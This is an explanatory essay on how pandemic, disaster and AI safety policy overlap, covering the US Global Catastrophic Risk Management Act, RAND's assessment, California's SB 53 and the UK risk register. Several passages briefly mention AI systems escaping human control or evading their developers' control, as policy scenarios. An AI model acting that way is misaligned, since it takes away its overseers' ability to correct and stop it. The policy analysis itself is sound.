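# Pandemic Prevention, Catastrophic Disaster Policy and AI Safety Policy: Shared Institutions, Shared Framings and Competing Claims

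## Why pandemics, disasters and AI are treated as one group of risks

Pandemic prevention, disaster policy and AI safety policy all deal with events that could kill very large numbers of people or cripple the institutions they depend on. These fields developed separately and still have mostly separate staffs, but since Covid-19, researchers, legislators and international officials have often grouped them under the heading of global catastrophic risk.

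Pandemic policy aims to stop infectious disease outbreaks from spreading worldwide, and to limit deaths when that fails. Epidemiologists, doctors, vaccine developers and health ministries do most of the work, and the World Health Organization coordinates between countries. They rely on disease surveillance, laboratory safety rules, vaccines and stocks of protective equipment. One branch, biosecurity, deals with dangerous organisms released by accident or on purpose.

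Disaster policy covers floods, earthquakes, storms and industrial accidents. It also covers extreme events, such as a volcanic eruption large enough to ruin harvests on several continents. Civil protection agencies, engineers, fire services and insurers write building codes, run warning systems and plan evacuations. The United Nations has an Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR).

AI safety policy is the youngest of the three fields. It consists of laws, standards and public programmes meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to help make a weapon, or from loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Much of the expertise is in the companies that build the systems, and the rest is in government institutes, universities and non-profit organisations. The usual policy tools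 are tests of what a model can do, reporting duties, and published safety policies that developers set for themselves.

Emergency planners divide their work by timing. Prevention keeps an event from happening, and preparedness is what people build beforehand in case it happens anyway. Response limits the harm during the event, and recovery repairs the damage afterwards.

| | Pandemic | River flood | AI |
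|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Containment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses | A dam that holds back high water | Withholding a model that fails a safety test |
| Preparedness | Stocks of masks and antiviral drugs | Sirens and evacuation plans | Rehearsing who acts if a system escapes human control |
| Response | Testing, isolation and vaccination | Rescue boats and emergency shelter | Shutting the system down and cutting its network access |
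| Recovery | Working through postponed operations | Rebuilding homes and roads | Rebuilding damaged computer networks |

The importance of each stage depends on the hazard. Nobody yet knows how to prevent a large volcanic eruption, so policy on volcanoes is nearly all preparedness. Only prevention can help with an event that would leave no survivors.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

Some disaster specialists use the definition of global catastrophic risks in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for UNDRR (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). It covers events that could cause disaster beyond the combined power of governments and companies to control. Such an event might kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or alter humanity's course, but recovery would remain possible. The briefing defines existential risks as events that could cause human extinction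 or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

They concede that the 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and other researchers have proposed 25 per cent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The threshold still helps to show the scale involved. Covid-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, and Stauffer and colleagues estimate that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger. Ten per cent of the world's eight billion people would be 800 million deaths, which is 40 times the upper Covid-19 estimate and about 130 times the lower one. Covid-19, the usual example, therefore falls well below the threshold.

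Sources differ on how the two terms relate. The clause about recovery makes them mutually exclusive, but *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) treats existential risk as the most extreme kind of global catastrophic risk. That usage is more convenient because a single cause, such as an engineered virus, could lead to either outcome. Many philosophers define existential risk more broadly, to include a permanent loss of humanity's potential, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. The US Congress has written its own definitions into law.

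### How the grouping arose

Modern worry about a man-made end to civilisation began with nuclear weapons. Jehn and colleagues trace it from the warnings of the atomic scientists and the anti-nuclear movement around Bertrand Russell, through concern about climate change, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited the book that made the term "global catastrophic risk" known. They defined it as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, a definition broad enough to cover almost any large hazard.

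Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, attribute the grouping to a research community started by transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits through technology. At the start of the century, a group of them feared that uncontrolled advances in AI would destroy humanity and their own plans with it, and they gathered researchers around that concern. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, later brought in more researchers and resources, and outsiders joined for reasons of their own. In Beard and Hobson's view, this early history is still visible in the field's focus, perhaps disproportionate, on hazards from AI and biotechnology, two technologies that many of its members want to see developed.

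Health researchers also adopted the vocabulary. In 2017 Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues introduced the term "global catastrophic biological risk" to draw attention to the largest biological threats. Soon afterwards, the UNDRR briefing borrowed from biosecurity researchers in turn, defining a global catastrophe by generalising a definition they had written for biology.

Covid-19 then gave everyone a shared example. In his report *Our Common Agenda*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for work to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and he named animal-borne disease, climate change and new technology among their sources. UNDRR's catalogue of 302 hazards did not seem to include AI. For a briefing, Stauffer and colleagues surveyed specialists on which of those hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. The 254 responses they used put deadly pandemics among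 the top ten, and respondents pointed out that climate change and AI were missing. Only a small number of people rated each hazard. For international armed conflict, 26 thought it could escalate and none disagreed, while flash floods split respondents 38 to 39. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, where two of the briefing's authors worked, paid for the survey. The survey is fair evidence that some disaster specialists were ready to add AI to their list, but poor evidence of how dangerous AI is.

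The best-known statement of the grouping is a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that lowering the chance of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but leaders from Meta did not.

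The sentence commits its signatories to less than people often assume, because it gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. The word "extinction" applies only to AI, so the signatories did not claim that a pandemic could end the species, or that AI is as likely to cause harm as a virus. The Center for AI Safety went further in its headline, which put the danger "on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence's preamble had a milder aim. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it was meant to make it easier to voice concern about severe risks and to open up discussion. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter seeking a pause in AI development, a demand that the new text left out (Los Angeles Times, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, 2023). Executives who were building the technology could sign the second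 text without changing what they did.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, drew different lessons from pandemics and nuclear risk. He argued that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19, so institutions for AI should be set up before an emergency. He also argued that countries had managed to cooperate on nuclear risk, so they could do the same for AI. These arguments are about foresight and diplomacy, and don't depend on AI resembling a virus or a bomb.

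### The place of AI in the research

Academic work on global catastrophe also leans towards AI. Jehn and colleagues searched the OpenAlex database in July 2024 for documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped documents whose reference lists overlapped, discarded the irrelevant groups, and reviewed 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and governance. Output grew from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change close behind.

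Whether this is a shift depends on the starting point. Jehn and colleagues write that attention to AI risk has intensified over time, but they also find that the clusters' shares have stayed fairly similar since 2010. Both findings can be true if the main shift happened earlier, from nuclear war, the original concern, to AI, the subject of much of the first work published under the new names. Since then, the literature has mostly grown in volume. The clearest recent change was towards disease. In 2020 the number of new pandemic papers rose while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed flat, and the reviewers suspect that researchers put aside work on other catastrophes to study Covid-19.

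The search also undercounts some fields and overcounts others. Technical AI safety researchers publish much of their work on web forums that OpenAlex does not index, so the count understates AI. Scholars of nuclear war had their own field decades before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk, and they do not form a cluster. Jehn and colleagues note that most authors in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" loosely to mean something very bad, rather than in Bostrom's sense. A quarter is therefore AI's share among people who use this vocabulary, not its share of worldwide effort. In the UN digital library, by contrast, an earlier study found that 69 per cent of mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

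### Arguments for and against the grouping

Pandemics, disasters and AI are grouped together largely because governments have similar political reasons to neglect them. Extreme events are rare, so few officials have lived through one and there is little past data to plan from. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the resulting neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons". People overlook dangers they have never experienced, and an enormous death toll moves them less than the detailed story of one death. The law is also a poor deterrent, because someone whose act would destroy the courts has little reason to fear prosecution. A minister who funds prevention, whether a vaccine stockpile or an AI testing institute, spends the money now and, if it works, has no visible result to point to.

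Whoever pays for prevention also receives only part of the benefit. A country that stops an outbreak at its source or restrains a dangerous AI project protects neighbours who contributed nothing. Future generations would benefit too, but they have no vote. The argument depends less on future generations than their prominence in it suggests. Seth Baum, one of the field's most prolific authors, concluded that most measures against global catastrophe are worth taking for the sake of the near future alone, and that only some depend on counting the distant future.

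Stauffer and colleagues go further and list ten characteristics that they say dangerous hazards share, including exponential growth, global reach, a tendency to overwhelm emergency services, and deep uncertainty. If hazards share these traits, a government can prepare for the traits without knowing which hazard will come. But the support for the list is thin, because they illustrate each trait mostly with a single type of hazard (pandemics for exponential growth, AI for uncertainty, armed conflict for irreversible change) and do not show that each hazard has most of the traits. The hazards have something closer to overlapping traits than a common set. A volcano, for example, has no technological origin and does not copy itself.

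A firmer link is that one of these risks can cause another. Someone could misuse AI in biological research to make a deadlier pathogen. The AI risk and the pandemic risk would then be the same event, and two ministries that didn't share information would each see only part of it.

The causes of these risks have little in common, which is an argument against grouping them. A natural pandemic starts when a pathogen mutates or passes from animals to people, an eruption starts underground, and companies deliberately build and sell advanced AI. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, a 2024 article by AI policy researcher Akash Wasil in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, contrasts AI with biology. Scientists understand biological agents far better than they understand frontier AI systems, and many of the AI systems that most worried experts did not yet exist. Governments regulate dangerous biological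 research and confine it to verified facilities, whereas private technology companies develop the most powerful AI. Biological threats all involve biological agents, while "AI risk" covers terrorists using a chatbot, a system that escapes control and a rival state that skips safeguards.

He overstates one of these contrasts, because biology has also moved faster than its regulators. In 2011 two research groups separately engineered strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily among mammals, and the argument over how to govern such work came after the experiments. The differences in evidence are harder to dismiss. Epidemiologists can study past outbreaks, and volcanologists can put the chance of a very large eruption at about one in six per century. No comparable record exists for the loss of control over an advanced AI, and some scholars think that people who warn of it overstate the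 danger and should attend to the risks from biotechnology or nuclear weapons instead. In their view, the grouping makes a disputed risk seem established.

On balance, pandemic, disaster and AI policy overlap mostly in budgets, foresight and coordination between agencies. They overlap much less in technical measures, where lessons from vaccines don't apply to AI model evaluations, or vice versa.

### The critique of hazard lists

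Some critics accept that these dangers belong together but object to listing them. Disaster researchers split risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a process that may do harm, such as a virus or a flood. Exposure is the presence of people and property in its path, and vulnerability is whatever makes them easy to harm. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, in a chapter of the anthology that Beard and Hobson edited, argue that research on existential risk has focused too much on hazards. They would start from vulnerabilities and exposures, such as accidents that tightly connected technologies make almost inevitable, institutions that fail or were never set up, and public distrust of the authorities. Any of these could turn a moderate hazard into a catastrophe, and fixing them would also help against hazards that nobody has thought to list.

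For another chapter, Lara Mani and two co-authors used this approach to map active volcanoes against the bottlenecks of world manufacturing and transport. They concluded that even a relatively small eruption near one of these bottlenecks could do harm on a global scale. Officials would overlook this risk if they ranked volcanoes by explosive force.

Cremer and Kemp, who each worked at one of the field's leading institutes, made a broader attack in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They judged existing methods "not yet fit for purpose" and possibly harmful. In their 2024 version, they criticise a "techno-utopian approach" that defines existential risk by the loss of vast future value rather than by human extinction. They argue that most people do not hold the ethical views behind that definition, and that it suits elites who themselves contribute to the danger. They also objected to the concentration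 of money, noting that Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by two billionaires, had given more than $14 million to Cremer's own institute. They want more participatory methods and open statements of the values behind them.

How the three fields rank depends on how the worst outcome is defined. If it is the loss of a vast technological future, a lasting AI takeover can outweigh any pandemic that leaves survivors, but pandemics rank higher if it is the death of people now alive. Wider participation would make the choice of definition more legitimate, though it is unclear whether it would also improve estimates of rare events.

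The reply to the critics is partly practical. Stauffer and colleagues use the same division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability but still begin with hazards, because planners need to know the hazard before they can identify what is exposed to it. Governments also work through agencies with defined duties, and leaving those duties unclear is itself a failure. Wasil gives an example in the Georgetown Security Studies Review. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, assigned threats to critical infrastructure to the Department of Homeland Security, model testing to the Department of Energy and the writing of voluntary standards to the Department of Commerce. It remained unclear which agency, if any, was to examine loss of control. Vulnerabilities also need an agency responsible for them, but no government has a department for public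 distrust, as nearly every government does for disease.

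## A US law that covers six catastrophic hazards

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers six hazards together. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster relief, to assess the risk of a worldwide catastrophe and plan how to keep Americans fed, sheltered and safe after a disaster that overwhelms normal relief. The Act names five specific hazards: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden and severe changes to the climate. The sixth is accidental or intentional threats from "emerging technologies", though the Act does not mention AI by name.

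### Who wanted the law, and what Congress took out

Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced the bill in June 2022 with the Democrat Gary Peters and two other senators. Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Dina Titus, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. Two former members of Congress, Carson and Rogers, argued publicly for the bill in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*. They said Covid-19 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine had exposed how far the government underrates some of the gravest risks. The health department already prepared for pandemics, NASA tracked asteroids and the State Department handled arms control, but each had its own priorities and budget. According to Carson and Rogers, nobody had ever assessed the risks across the whole government.

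Brad Carson, a former Under Secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, also had the narrower aim of using the assessment to inform plans for continuity of government. These plans cover the bunkers, emergency communications and lines of succession that would keep a constitutional government running after a disaster.

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as introduced in June, would have served that aim. It would have required the President to set up an interagency committee within 90 days and send Congress an assessment within a year. A further report, due 180 days later, would have evaluated whether the continuity plans could survive the catastrophes in the assessment and included a budget proposal. In December the Senate's homeland security committee replaced the whole text. Ten days later, the Act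 became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The enacted version has no interagency committee or continuity report, and it places the main duties on the Secretary of Homeland Security instead of the President. It also omits the June bill's review of how well the government's intelligence and early-warning systems work.

### What the Act requires

The law is now a short part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Secretary and the FEMA Administrator must coordinate their assessment with sixteen groups of senior officials, from the national security adviser and the director of the FBI to the heads of NASA and the US Geological Survey. The list includes three health officials, one of them responsible for preparedness and response, but no official whose title mentions AI. The officials whose roles come closest to AI are the President's science adviser and the Under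 Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology.

Congress was to receive the first assessment by 23 December 2023 and will receive another every ten years. Each must contain expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, an analysis of each major threat, a comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely, and a forecast of how the risk will change over the coming decade. The U.S. Code requires likelihoods for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but makes no such exception for the combined estimate. A ten-year cycle suits AI much less well than it suits asteroids, whose orbits hardly change between reports.

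The Act requires the Secretary to add an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans that FEMA maintains, which set out how federal agencies work together before and after a disaster. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, including food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. The planners must assume that several layers of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely inoperable, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or cannot help for some other reason. These requirements are the same whatever caused the disaster. This approach is called all-hazards planning, in which planners build general abilities to respond instead of writing a separate plan for each danger.

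FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. However, the annex has no deadline, so neither the exercise nor the report can come due until the department writes it. The June bill gave the President one year to produce the equivalent strategy, but the final law dropped that limit.

A closing clause gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports, and the Act provides no money. The Secretary would therefore need power from another law to stop a dangerous laboratory experiment, build a vaccine stockpile or make an AI company hand over its test results. The bill may have passed so easily because it took nothing away from the agencies on the list and imposed nothing on industry.

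### How large a catastrophe has to be

Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". In the Act, existential risk means only the potential for human extinction, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship could be at most a global catastrophe under this law.

Two other definitions cover smaller events. A "global catastrophic and existential threat" is one that may do significant harm to civilisation or cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, so a threat to the American power grid could qualify even if no other country lost power. A "catastrophic incident" is smaller still. It is a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", which could describe a severe hurricane. The annex is about catastrophic incidents, so FEMA would have reason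 to write it even if no global catastrophe ever happened.

The Act sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. A numerical threshold would make the definition easier to apply, but those proposed elsewhere have problems. One paper submitted to the UN's disaster office put the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Cancer kills about that many people every year and heart disease twice as many, yet neither is generally called a global catastrophe in this sense. The UN briefing's threshold of a tenth of humanity avoids this problem, but no pandemic of the past century would meet it.

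State laws on AI do set numerical thresholds, for harm on a far smaller scale. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but amendments agreed with the governor later brought the law closer to California's.

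If a chatbot helped someone make a nerve agent that killed 60 people, the incident would meet California's definition but fall far short of the federal one. A natural pandemic that killed 50 million people would meet the federal definition but not California's, because no AI model was involved. Some harms from AI would also meet only the federal definition. For example, governments and companies could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that people gradually lost control of their institutions. This could set back civilisation, but might never produce the single incident that California requires.

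These differences reflect the laws' different purposes. The federal definition sets the subject of a study, so its vagueness does little harm. California's figures help determine which dangers a company must assess and plan for. A threshold in the millions would have let companies ignore nearly every accident that might serve as a warning.

### RAND's assessment of the six hazards

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and FEMA commissioned the first assessment from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), came out in late October, about ten months after it was due to Congress. According to a notice in the front matter, the results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy.

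RAND had to decide what "emerging technologies" meant, and chose AI and synthetic biology (the design of organisms or parts of organisms). It covered synthetic biology under pandemics, which left AI as the sixth hazard. The six hazards fall short of the comprehensive list that Congress ordered. They do not include nanotechnology weapons, which were mentioned in a National Intelligence Council passage that Carson and Rogers had quoted in support of the bill, or severe solar storms, which appear in RAND's chapter on method only as a worked example.

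For each hazard, the researchers searched databases of unclassified scientific and government literature, then assessed what processes could cause a catastrophe, what it would do, how good the evidence is, how the risk might change in ten years, and what people could do about it. They sorted the consequences into four kinds: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", meaning the loss of health, ties to other people or control over one's surroundings. They defined the last kind loosely on purpose. Counting only deaths would have made it hard to describe several outcomes that people fear from AI, since a society could lose control of its own affairs without many people dying.

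Willis and colleagues describe how each catastrophe could unfold, step by step, so that planners can see where to intervene, rather than centring the work on a probability for each hazard. For several hazards there is too little evidence to calculate one, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and ancient, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. They argue that expert surveys would not solve this for the newest risks, since they would have little confidence in the resulting figures. They also object to comparing probabilities across hazards, because a frequency estimated from impact craters is a different sort of number from a guess about future governments' decisions, and comparing the two would obscure more than it clarified.

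Where they do give likelihoods, the figures bear them out.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Severe pandemic | No figure; human behaviour is making pandemics more likely | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
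| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Asteroid or comet | An object about 3 km across strikes roughly every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
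| Supervolcano | A supereruption roughly every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; incomplete on when, where and with what global effects |

Over the 30 years Congress asked about, the volcano figure works out at about 0.2 per cent and the asteroid figure at about 0.0003 per cent. The volcano figure covers only supereruptions, the top category on the scale and far rarer than other very large eruptions. These two figures can reasonably be added together. The nuclear estimate could be almost nothing or more than 80 per cent, so including it would make both of them negligible in the total, and AI lacks even an estimate that uncertain.

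Still, Congress asked for expert estimates of the combined risk, and RAND's list of its tasks does not include producing one. A wide range, clearly labeled as uncertain, would have come closer to the request. Officials who divide a budget between hazards have to judge how likely each one is, and nobody can check those judgments unless the officials write down the numbers. The UK government scores the likelihood of the risks on its national register.

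Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. They expect the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall, and the other four to increase because of human activity, though they could not say by how much for AI. In their worst case for nuclear war, hundreds of millions of people die directly and billions indirectly, and the ecological damage could lead to extinction.

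RAND's treatment of climate change attracted the most pointed outside comment. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, welcomed the assessment and concluded from it that climate change "is not an existential risk". That is a fair reading under the Act's definition, which requires extinction. RAND found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill a quarter of the population in a single event, and judged that even the cumulative deaths over a century would not reach that level. But the passage Pielke quotes on global catastrophe is more guarded, because it concerns "any one mechanism" of climate damage, and several mechanisms acting together could do more harm. RAND had also argued that deaths alone are a poor test of catastrophe. Separately, Pielke worries more about dangers that receive little attention.

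### AI and pandemics side by side

AI and pandemics differ widely in RAND's summary tables, and the difference looks greatest in the table that lists what governments could do.

| Aim | AI | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Make it less likely | Develop safe and trustworthy systems; pause development until safety protocols exist | Reduce activities that start pandemics; vaccinate against the likeliest threats |
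| Interrupt the causes | Oversight; human control of high-risk decisions; monitoring after release; ability to roll systems back | Tackle encroachment on habitats, unsafe experiments and misuse of technology |
| Reduce the severity | No separate entry | Prepare in advance; build confidence in the responsible institutions |
| Respond and recover | "Not applicable" | Develop medical countermeasures faster; communicate better |

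The stated reason for the "not applicable" is uncertainty about how an AI catastrophe would happen and what it would look like. The evidence on pandemics has a similar gap. Strong evidence supports the forecast of more natural pandemics, but Willis and colleagues found little evidence about the risk from a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen. They still list a response to pandemics of every origin.

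They can do so because the response to a disease depends much less on its cause than on its effects. A virus built in a laboratory still spreads between people, makes them ill and fills hospitals. Doctors would isolate patients and companies would develop a vaccine, much as they would for a virus that came from bats. Harm from AI could take more varied forms, such as an epidemic, a failed power grid, a run on the banks or a slow loss of human control, and each would require different people and equipment. So the difference between the two columns is partly real, and it has more to do with the variety of possible harms than with their likelihood.

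That is a reason to write several response plans for AI, though, rather than none. The first consequence RAND lists for AI is that it amplifies existing risks, including pandemics and nuclear war. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen, the responses in the table's pandemic column would apply. If a model brought down the electricity supply, emergency managers would need generators, fuel and clean water, as they would after a storm. The table lists the ability to roll back a faulty system under interrupting the causes, but people would also use it once the trouble had started.

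RAND was less strict with other hazards. For supervolcanoes, its table includes untested ideas such as catching the erupted material with stratospheric tents or "sky bots". By that standard, a list of telephone numbers at the main AI companies and cloud providers also belongs in the table.

The blank is easier to defend as a description of the literature than as guidance to officials. RAND reviewed published work, and in 2024 little of that work dealt with AI emergencies. "Unknown" or "not yet developed" would have been accurate. "Not applicable" suggests that the question doesn't arise, which fits poorly with RAND's own advice to adapt planning to uncertainties that no research will resolve. However, RAND also recommends that governments develop plans when an assessment rests on adequate evidence. Followed strictly, that recommendation would leave AI without a plan until after the first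 disaster. Researchers, some of them at RAND, have since drafted response plans for a loss of control over AI.

### The missing annex and the uncertain future of FEMA

The annex on basic needs would fill part of the gap, since it applies to any disaster that knocks out infrastructure and local government. Before the Act, FEMA's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) set out a strategy for an accelerated national response to a catastrophe, and Congress called its own version an "enhanced" annex.

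There is no public sign of the enhanced annex or of the exercise that should follow it. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) listed five incident annexes, which cover food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical spills. That plan came out three months after the Act, too soon to expect another annex, but none has appeared publicly since. This is weak evidence that the annex doesn't exist, because FEMA keeps some of its plans off public websites for security reasons. The 2023 plan is due for review every four years, so 2027 would be a natural time to add the annex.

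Biological incidents again have a much longer planning history than AI, which is not among the five. The current annex, FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2020), replaced versions from 2008 and 2017.

FEMA could take part in an AI emergency without a dedicated plan, but its legal footing would be less certain. Most of its work takes place under the Stafford Act, which applies to disasters the President declares. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), that work covers natural disasters, and fires, floods and explosions whatever their cause. The President also used the Act for Covid-19. If an AI system's cyberattack shut down hospitals without causing a fire, flood or explosion, the Act might not cover it. Before Congress narrowed the legal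 definitions, President Carter declared emergencies for chemical waste at Love Canal in New York and for the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida. Both declarations were controversial.

The President can still send FEMA to help outside the Stafford Act, and presidents have done so increasingly often. FEMA deployed for eleven such incidents in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 it also assisted with 84 declared emergencies and major disasters. The Congressional Research Service notes concerns that the agency is short of staff and that the growing workload could reduce its capacity to coordinate.

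FEMA's survival has been in doubt since January 2025. President Trump has suggested dissolving it in its current form, and his administration wants the states to do more of the preparation, response and recovery. A council he set up to review the agency issued its final report on 7 May 2026, with proposals that would significantly change FEMA's assistance and mitigation grants. Some bills in Congress would make FEMA an independent, cabinet-level agency, while others would abolish it and give the states block grants. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* explains that one of these bills would widen aid to households and distribute some of the money for reducing future disaster risk by formula. By late June 2026 it was still unclear what any reform would look like.

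Each of these options would affect the 2022 Act, which assigns its duties to named officials. If FEMA left the department, the Secretary and the Administrator would have to produce the assessment and the annex from separate organisations. If Congress abolished the agency, it would need to assign someone else to lead the exercise. A larger role for the states might work well for ordinary floods and storms, where local officials know the area. But the Act requires planners to assume that state and local governments have largely stopped working, in which case nobody would be able to spend a block grant.

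## The UK risk register before Covid-19 and its treatment of AI

The UK government routinely compares the probabilities of different hazards, a kind of comparison that RAND's researchers objected to. Officials score each national risk for likelihood and impact, and plot the scores on a single grid. The full results go into the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The public version is the National Risk Register. Its latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026.

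### How officials score a risk

Each risk has a lead government department responsible for assessing it and planning for it. With help from outside experts, officials first write a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the current pandemic scenario, a previously unknown pathogen causes illness in up to half the population.

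The department then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. According to a document in evidence at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across departments, sent the department a spreadsheet and guidance for this step once the scenario was agreed. Groups of specialists in subjects such as natural hazards, cyber attacks and behavioural science helped to keep the standard of the estimates consistent.

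Likelihood has five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent. The figure is the chance of the scenario happening in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or in the next two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because those threats change faster. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and the environment, and the most severe consequences determine the score.

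A pandemic scores 5 for impact and falls in the 5 to 25 per cent band for likelihood, which is roughly 1 to 6 per cent a year. Of the register's 87 risks, only a failure of the water supply is in the same square of the grid. The impact scale stops at "catastrophic", so a pandemic that killed half a million people in Britain and one that killed 30 million would both score 5. The grid therefore suits national emergencies better than the global catastrophes that Congress had in mind.

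Officials also use the scenarios to identify consequences that several risks share, such as power cuts or large numbers of casualties. The government maintains stockpiles and response teams for those consequences whatever their cause, which is the all-hazards approach that Congress also chose for FEMA's annex. The Cabinet Office then uses the regular National Capabilities Assessment to check whether the government could cope with the worst cases.

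### Influenza and the wrong pandemic plan

Officials used a similar method before Covid-19. They chose a reasonable worst case for each of some 80 types of event that might happen within five years, according to chapter 3 of the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020. Officials had therefore ranked the right kind of disaster first more than a decade before it happened.

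The 2017 register's scenario for emerging infectious diseases, the category that included new coronaviruses, was too mild. In it, several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die, but Covid-19's death toll in the UK passed 200,000. That toll was within the range in the register's separate entry for pandemic influenza, which was 20,000 to 750,000 deaths.

The Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its July 2024 report on preparedness that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the risk assessment for relying too heavily on a single scenario, and found that planners had concentrated on coping with the disease's effects and neglected ways to stop it spreading. That focus made some sense for influenza, which often passes from one person to the next within two or three days, too fast for contact tracers to keep up once many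 people are ill. Covid-19 spread more slowly from person to person, so tracing had a better chance of working, but the UK had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand quickly.

Mengesha and colleagues blame the failure on planners not anticipating that people without symptoms would spread the virus. That was a serious gap, but it doesn't fully explain the failure. In March 2020 the UK stopped testing most people with symptoms because it had too few tests. Even a plan only for people with symptoms would have needed far more testing than the country had.

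Other failures had little to do with the choice of scenario, and would have left the country poorly prepared even for pandemic influenza, the risk officials rated highest. The government ran an exercise on a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016 and another, Exercise Cygnus, on pandemic influenza that October. Cygnus showed that existing plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The Inquiry found that the government had not learned enough from such exercises. Officials had not updated the national pandemic strategy since 2011, and some preparedness work stopped when staff moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

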